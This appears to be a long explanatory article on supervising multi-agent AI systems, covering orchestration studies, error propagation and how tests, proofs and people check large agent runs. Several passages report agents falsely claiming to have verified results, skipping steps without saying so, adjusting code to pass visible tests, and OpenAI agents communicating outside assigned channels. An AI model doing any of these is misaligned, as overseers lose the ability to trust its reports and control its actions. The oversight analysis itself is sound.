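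In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), an orchestrator talked to simulated customers and sent orders to a database agent, but had no descriptions of that agent's tools. Of 2,744 orders to change a record, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 19% used the wrong labels, and the system corrected these. The database agent refused or diverted 41% and reported back. Specialists can therefore repair or reject a bad instruction, but each repair uses up some of the effort that dividing the work should save.

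### Fitting the results into a summary

Specialist agents are meant to discard most of what they read. Suppose 12 of them each read 100,000 tokens and return 2,000, and the orchestrator turns these results into a 2,000-token report, one six-hundredth the length of the sources. At the reading speed assumed in Anthropic's workforce study, a person would need six minutes to read the report instead of 60 hours to read the sources. The report's value therefore depends on what the agents kept.

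The orchestrator's capacity limits how much each specialist can send it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) writes the condition as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m the length of each agent's message and W the amount of text the orchestrator can hold. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, 12 specialists can return at most about 16,700 each, and 100 specialists only 2,000 each. An organisation can get around this by adding a layer of agents that condense the specialists' summaries, but this increases the control loss that Williamson described in firms.

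Agents lose doubts more easily than facts. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one group, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. Neither group had an orchestrator, but an orchestrator that merges several answers into one could make either mistake.

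Ordinary software can prevent some losses. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed checks at every handoff, for instance that all required fields are present and that names agree from one handoff to the next. These checks can't verify that the contents of a field are true. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking every part also doesn't replace checking the whole. If one specialist lists a company's board as of January and another lists a different company's board as of June, both lists can be right, but a director who moved from the first company to the second in March will appear on both.

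### Better coordination or more computing?

On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 specialists did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while its single agents used about four times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. At least part of the 90.2% improvement may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

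Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools and prompts and roughly the same computing budget. In one team the agents worked separately and software simply joined their answers together. In the second an orchestrator directed them, in the third they debated as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. With nine models and six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations. Average success rates for the single agent and the team with only an orchestrator were:

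| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator and specialists | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software problems | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions split naturally among specialists. One could read the news, another could read a company's official filings and a third could study its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had no such natural split. A single agent built a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. For the same task, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one specialist, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, even though every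 agent could already see the inventory.

Averaged over all six sets of tasks, the orchestrated team succeeded 46.3% of the time and the single agent 46.6%, although the team took almost four times as many turns. In web research, the team's gain nearly vanished once the budgets were similar. The tests and models were different from Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's figure, but it fits the explanation that extra tokens produced much of the gain Anthropic saw.

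Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. They call it a practical guide, not a law. Even below that level, an orchestrator may not help. On the command-line tasks, the single agent's success rate was well below 45%, and the orchestrated team still did worse.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in October 2026 with about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent that handled the whole conversation with an orchestrator that worked with a database agent and a policy adviser. The orchestrated system did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of the 13, the rule predicted a gain because the single agent was clearly below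 45%, but the orchestrated system scored 13 and 22 percentage points lower.

These losses are partly due to the particular design. The orchestrated system had a token limit of four times what most single-agent conversations needed, and it often ran out. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in three combinations, the orchestrated system at best matched the single agent, in one case using 5.5 times the tokens. They also found a way to give the orchestrator the missing tool descriptions. In a small trial, this raised the share of orders carried out as written to 13 of 18, but they did not repeat the full experiment. All six models were small or inexpensive, so a stronger orchestrator might do better.

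Adding an orchestrator sent more work back to people in 150 telephone-company conversations with the weakest OpenAI model. The single agent handed 79 customers over to a human employee, and the orchestrated system handed over 120.

Researchers also disagree about how large a team can usefully become. Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), by contrast, results kept improving up to 128 agents. Those agents had no assigned jobs and posted their findings to a shared store, where citations from other agents marked the useful ones. The paper attributes the decline usually seen as teams grow to agents having to read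 too much of each other's output. An agent that always failed did little harm, because no other agent was waiting for it. However, a person supervising such a group has no orchestrator to ask for a report and no list of which agent was supposed to do what.

All of these experiments compare a team with a single agent, but the supervisor of twelve specialists is choosing between directing them personally and using an orchestrator. An orchestrated team that only ties with a single agent could still be worthwhile if it saves the supervisor an afternoon. The closest comparison in Kim and colleagues' data is between the team with an orchestrator, which succeeded 46.3% of the time, and the team whose answers nobody reconciled, which succeeded 37.0% of the time. A person directing the agents would reconcile some of their answers, so the orchestrator's benefit over direct supervision is probably smaller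 than nine percentage points and could be negative.

### How far an error travels

In the scaling study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked separately, but only 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, from the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the token-based measure was not significantly related to performance.

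The orchestrator lowered the rate at which agents forgot facts they had already established from a baseline of 16–25% to 8.3%, and the rate of self-contradictions from 12–19% to 9.1%. Misunderstandings between agents, which a single agent can't have, added 1.8%.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one error reaches the final result. If a task has n parts, a specialist gets each part wrong with probability p, and the orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, then

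chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With p = 10%, the formula gives:

| Share of errors the orchestrator catches | 3 parts | 12 parts | 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 72% | 99% |
| 50% | 14% | 46% | 92% |
| 75% | 7% | 26% | 72% |
| 90% | 3% | 11% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

An orchestrator that catches enough errors for three specialists may catch far too few for fifty. To keep the whole result as reliable as one specialist's part, it has to catch about 91% of the errors when there are 12 parts and 98% when there are 50. The formula counts the whole result as a failure if it contains a single error, which is reasonable for a program that one error would stop from running but too strict for a long list of directors with one wrong name.

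It also assumes that specialists err independently and that the orchestrator is equally good at catching every error. Neither assumption is likely to hold when all the agents run on the same model, and an orchestrator that wrote a misleading instruction is unlikely to flag the problem when every specialist follows it.

### When specialists depart from the plan

A specialist that changes its instructions can correct a bad plan or ruin a good one. Jiang and colleagues compared the orchestrator's plan with what the specialists did in 2,650 test cases, and found that the specialists followed the plan in 82.7% of them. Accuracy averaged 52.5% in those cases, and the researchers report a 26.2% drop when specialists departed from the plan.

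| Type of departure | Share of departures | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a tool | 59.0% | −39.1% |
| Changing the settings for a tool | 20.3% | +9.9% |
| Several changes together | 17.2% | −30.3% |
| Adding a tool | 3.5% | No significant effect |

Part of this result follows from the scoring, which makes it weaker evidence that specialists should follow the plan. Each test case had a list of expected tools, and the tool score was the share of that list the system used. Leaving out a listed tool lowers the score, while adding an unnecessary one does not. Specialists may also depart more often from plans that were already faulty, in which case the bad plan causes both the departure and the low score. The improvement from changing settings is more informative, because it suggests that specialists have better information about some details than the orchestrator does.

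In these tests, about half of all runs scored above 70%, 46% scored below 30%, and hardly any fell in between. Runs with a sound plan usually succeeded throughout, while an early mistake usually ruined the rest of the run. A stronger model improved results far more as the orchestrator than as a specialist. In web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that strong specialists mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The difference is probably due to which agent makes the hard decisions. The building orchestrator often chose the tools and filled in their settings, while a web specialist has to decide which page to believe.

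The models in *OptAgent* were small even for their time, the largest being GPT-4o mini or a model with 30 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the supervision problem doesn't depend on the percentages, because if a specialist skips a step and doesn't mention it in its result, the orchestrator will report the step as done.

### Where failures begin

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied failures in teams of agents generally. Human experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records of agents at work, and the researchers then used these categories to classify failures in 1,642 records from seven software frameworks. They attribute 44.2% of the failures to system design, a category that includes agents disobeying the task or their role. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for example when one didn't ask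 for clarification or ignored what another had found. The remaining 23.5% were failures in checking the work, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a run fails. The frameworks also used older models, and the frequencies of individual failures changed between versions of the paper. The broad division is still useful to a supervisor, because it implies that more checking at the end would address only some of the failures. Better instructions and handoffs would prevent many before there was a result to check.

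Successful runs do seem to involve better checking than failed ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same scheme to three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent had wrongly approved something in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so an agent's report that it has "verified" a result is weak evidence by itself, at least with that model.

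### The errors that reach the person

Two orchestrators can get the same score on a test that counts only correct answers, even if one's failures are harder for a supervisor to find. Suppose both are given 100 questions and answer 95 correctly. The first leaves the other five blank and explains that it found no source, while the second fills them in with plausible but wrong guesses. The supervisor can deal with the first orchestrator's failures in a few minutes, but has to check all 100 of the second's answers to be sure of finding the wrong ones.

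Yang and Shi found a similar difference. In 1,950 conversations with each system, the single agent made 55 wrongful changes to customers' records and the orchestrated system made 43, a difference too small to count as a real reduction. The orchestrated system failed to make a needed change 268 times, compared with 126 for the single agent, and ran out of tokens 666 times. A customer may notice a missing change at once, but a wrongful change can go unnoticed for weeks. A judge model also found that the single agent had done or offered something the policy forbids in 27 of the 415 airline conversations counted as successes, and the orchestrated system in 17 of 332.

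An orchestrator also changes which errors are left. Suppose the specialists make 100 mistakes, 20 of which the orchestrator would also make. If it catches 25% of those 20 and 90% of the other 80, it misses 15 and 8 respectively, so it catches 77% overall. About two thirds of the errors that reach the person are then ones the orchestrator would also make, and they appear in a report it wrote. A second checker with the same strengths and weaknesses would reduce the 23 remaining errors to about 12, of which about 11 would be ones both checkers are prone to make.

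The early agents in Anthropic's research system shared a weakness of this sort. They consistently preferred web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. The citation agent didn't solve this, since a claim can match a poor source. Human testers noticed the pattern because they looked at the sources as well as the answers, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions.

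Using a different model for the orchestrator might make its mistakes less like the specialists'. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures of models on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. The comparison doesn't show whether the mixed teams were better at catching each other's errors. A company might accept a somewhat weaker team to get a checker that makes different mistakes, but it would have to measure both the drop in performance and the improvement in catching errors.

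Some results are also hard for anyone to check. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in programming, where software can test the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge the result, and in long-term planning an early error can affect every later step before anyone has an answer to check it against. Agents often misstate their confidence, so the person can't check only the parts the orchestrator seems unsure about.

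None of these experiments measures how well the human supervisor detects errors. Kim and colleagues, Yang and Shi, and Jiang and colleagues scored the systems against known answers or expected actions. Cemri and colleagues' experts read the agents' full records. In practice, a supervisor usually has no answer key and reads a page or two written by the orchestrator.

Researchers could also measure this with the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend for testing reviewers. Out of 20 specialists, three might return an error message and three a plausible wrong answer. Researchers would first count how many of the six problems the orchestrator's report mentions, with the orchestrator running on the same model as the specialists and then on a different one. They would then give some people only the report and others the report with the specialists' raw results, and count how many of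 the six problems each person finds. Both groups would have the same time limit, because with unlimited time the second group could redo the orchestrator's work.

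## Runs of many agents checked by tests, proofs or people

For some kinds of work, a program can check whether the results are correct, a check that supervisors usually lack. People have let far larger groups of agents do such work with little supervision. In 2026, companies ran groups of 16, several hundred and about 10,000 agents this way. In another project, AI looked for security flaws, but people still had to confirm, report and fix them, and soon fell far behind.

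### A compiler built against tests

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can carry out. The agents worked for two weeks, used nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines, builds a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

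The agents chose their own tasks, without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by saving a small file with the task's name, worked on its own copy of the code, merged the result and picked another task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose again. Carlini switched off the permission prompts, so nobody approved individual actions, and ran the agents in isolated containers without internet access.

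The agents wrote 140 million tokens. At the reading speed assumed in Anthropic's workforce study, one person would need 7,000 hours, or about three and a half working years, to read them. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the agents' environment instead. When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Carlini designed a test for it. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. The agents also tended to spend hours running tests, so Carlini gave them a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests.

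The tests also divided up the work, which is part of an orchestrator's job, because each failing test was a separate task. This stopped working when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

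The agents' compiler scored high on tests but still had many problems. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Its code for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors came to over 60 kilobytes, nearly twice the limit, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, which "is rarely the case".

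### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor also began with agents of equal rank. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) explains why this failed. The agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which each had to lock before changing it. Some held the lock too long or crashed without releasing it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks ended the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole project work.

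Carlini's agents had no one in charge either, but they could tell from failing tests what needed doing, including the difficult parts. Cursor's agents had to infer this from what the others were doing. That may explain why Carlini's agents managed without an orchestrator and Cursor's didn't, though the models and the projects also differed.

Cursor then gave its agents different roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can launch further planners for particular areas. Each worker finishes one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and if so, the next cycle starts afresh. Cursor also tried an "integrator" that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it held up more work than it helped.

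With this arrangement, hundreds of agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin acknowledged in a July sequel, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In another run, agents spent three weeks converting part of Cursor's own code to a different framework, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the company's automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

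The July experiment had a better check. Cursor gave its agents the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked them to rebuild the program without access to its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the result on millions of database queries with known answers. It kept this test hidden from the agents, so they couldn't write code just to pass it. Cursor's staff also looked through the code and the runs for shortcuts.

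They compared the earlier system with a new one, using the same models and the same time:

| Measure | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, four combinations of models | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Conflicting changes, Grok 4.5 agents | Over 70,000 before Cursor stopped the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Final score, Fable 5 planners | 100% | 100% |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 planners | 64,305 | 9,908 |

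In the earlier system, planners that didn't know about each other sometimes built the same component twice. Under the new rules, planners may not leave design decisions to others, and agents must record each decision in a shared document. A neutral agent resolves conflicting changes. Several agents review the work. Some see a worker's full record, some see only its output, and some run on a different model. Lin suspects that these reviews contributed a lot to the quality but reports no separate measurement of their effect.

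The last two rows of the table are the most useful for a supervisor. Two programs got the same perfect score, but one had six and a half times as much code, which somebody would have to maintain. The test checked only whether queries returned the right answers, so the score didn't reflect the extra code.

The person's job in this experiment was mainly to say what the program should do, and Lin expects a good description of intent to be the scarce resource in software engineering. For SQLite, other people had already written the test and 835 pages of description, neither of which most projects have when they start.

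### A theorem from 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and this is one of its official forms. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people who refer to the problem mean the version without an outside force. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of that version in November.

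OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to disprove it. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the successful group, which had about 10,000 agents. OpenAI doesn't report how many people directed the work, so the number of agents per person is unknown.

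The agents had a proof after 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On this problem alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person 6.5 million hours to read. The Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it either, because anyone can run the check.

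People still have to check that the statement Lean verified is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. If the agents had defined "smooth" too loosely, Lean could have accepted a correct proof of a different theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions takes expertise, but the time it takes doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, reportedly runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

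A checked theorem doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original argument was sound.

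Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest version in Lean needs five, so Lean has checked a weaker claim than the paper makes. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't argue that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate has to check the written argument separately.

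### Checking how the agents behaved

A proof checker examines only the finished proof. Agents could submit the same file whether they worked out the argument themselves, copied it from someone's unpublished notes or broke into another computer to get it, so no check of the file can show which they did. The same is true of tests on finished code.

The origin of this proof is in dispute, and Lean can't settle it because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related equations, partly using OpenAI's models. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to that work. OpenAI denies that they saw any of it before its release, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

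OpenAI also says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, but The Next Web points out that outsiders can't verify this. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics website, suggests that mathematicians demand a record of the agents, training data and prompts behind the result. This would help, but prompts record only what people asked for. To find out what the agents did, an investigator would also need their messages, the commands they ran and the files they opened. Outside investigators, including METR in August 2026 and Redwood Research, needed such records to study OpenAI agents that had communicated outside their assigned channels. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts.

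Checking the agents' conduct also takes longer as the run grows. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 7,500 hours to look at the 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. Other agents could search the messages, but then somebody would have to find out what those agents miss.

Restricting what agents can do takes less work than reading their sessions afterwards. Carlini didn't have to read 2,000 sessions to know that no agent had downloaded an existing compiler, because the containers had no internet connection. A person only has to check that the restriction works, and can do so before the run starts. But a restriction covers only the behaviour it prevents. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut itself down from inside its container, and an agent could just as easily have deleted other agents' work.

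### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which is often maintained by a few volunteers. Finding possible flaws was now easier than dealing with them, because somebody still had to confirm each one, judge how serious it was, report it privately and write a fix that didn't break anything else.

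The figures for May are Anthropic's, as reported by skybrian (2026) in *Project Glasswing*, by Daily Security Review in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* and by Openwall (2026). The later figures come from the security company VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger. The total in the first row is inferred from the percentages in that analysis.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | Five months into the project |
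|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | About 26,000 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 |

Of the 23,019 possible flaws in May, the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity, and reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as that serious. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 950 more flaws and maintainers fixed 105 more, or roughly nine new reports for every fix. Anthropic has withdrawn 245 of the reported flaws, nearly a tenth.

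Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to sort, report and patch flaws. In a passage reproduced by longform.social, it adds that maintainers were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's reviewers do part of the checking before they send a report. The rest of the work goes to maintainers, who did not start the agents and gain no time from them.

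Some delay is normal, and Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about. Anthropic usually publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch. But even if all 202 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 13% of them about three months later.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) suspects that something is wrong with the data. He finds it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. The objection is fair, but publishing an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. Only a few people can safely check such a flaw, which is another reason the work moves slowly, whereas anyone can download and check OpenAI's Lean proof.

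### How far cheap checking extends a person's reach

All four cases fit a simple rule: the cheaper it is to check a result, the more agents one person can put to work. Suppose the person has H hours, spends S of them preparing a check, and then needs c hours for each result, including any follow-up. The number of results they can handle is

results = (H − S) / c

Someone with 40 hours can review 40 results at an hour each. If they spend 30 of those hours writing tests that cut each review to a minute, they can review 600. The tests save time once there are more than about 30 results. Carlini spent a lot of time up front and little on each result. In Project Glasswing, the time per result stayed high because each flaw needed its own investigation and fix.

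Mathematics offers a fairer comparison, since the field and the kind of agent stay much the same while the effort needed to check results changes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and about half were still unverified, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of agents work on optimisation and several areas of physical science for a few weeks. They estimate that a full review of the notes, drafts and proofs would take them months, although some of the results had passed a proof checker. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but even correct results take time to check, and people also have to decide whether they are new and useful.

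The rule depends on how good the check is. Suppose agents keep trying until an attempt passes a test. Let r be the share of attempts that are right and w the share of wrong attempts that pass anyway. If every right attempt passes, the share of accepted results that are right is

r / (r + (1 − r)w)

| Share of attempts that are right | Test passes 10% of wrong attempts | Test passes 1% | Test passes 0.1% |
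|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 83% |

A test that works well on easy tasks, where agents are usually right, can be nearly useless on hard ones. If almost every attempt is wrong, most of the attempts that pass are wrong ones the test failed to catch. Adding agents doesn't raise the share of passing attempts that are right. It only makes it more likely that something passes, even on a problem that none of the agents can solve.

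This is why 10,000 agents could work on a famous open problem without leaving mathematicians to sort through masses of false proofs. For a given formal statement, Lean passes almost no wrong proofs, so it hardly matters how many attempts fail first. Ordinary software tests are much weaker. If the agents can see the tests, they may also adjust wrong code until it passes, which raises w. Hiding the tests, as Cursor did, prevents this but also removes the guidance that Carlini's agents relied on. A developer can guide the agents with one set of tests and keep another hidden for the final check.

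The developer can also estimate w before a large run by planting 100 faults in working code and counting how many the tests miss. If the tests miss ten, the first column of the table applies, and the tests are adequate only for work the agents usually get right. The real figure may be higher, because the faults a developer thinks of planting are often ones the tests already cover. Some faults, such as 64,305 lines of code where 9,908 would do, don't make any test fail, so a person still has to look for them.
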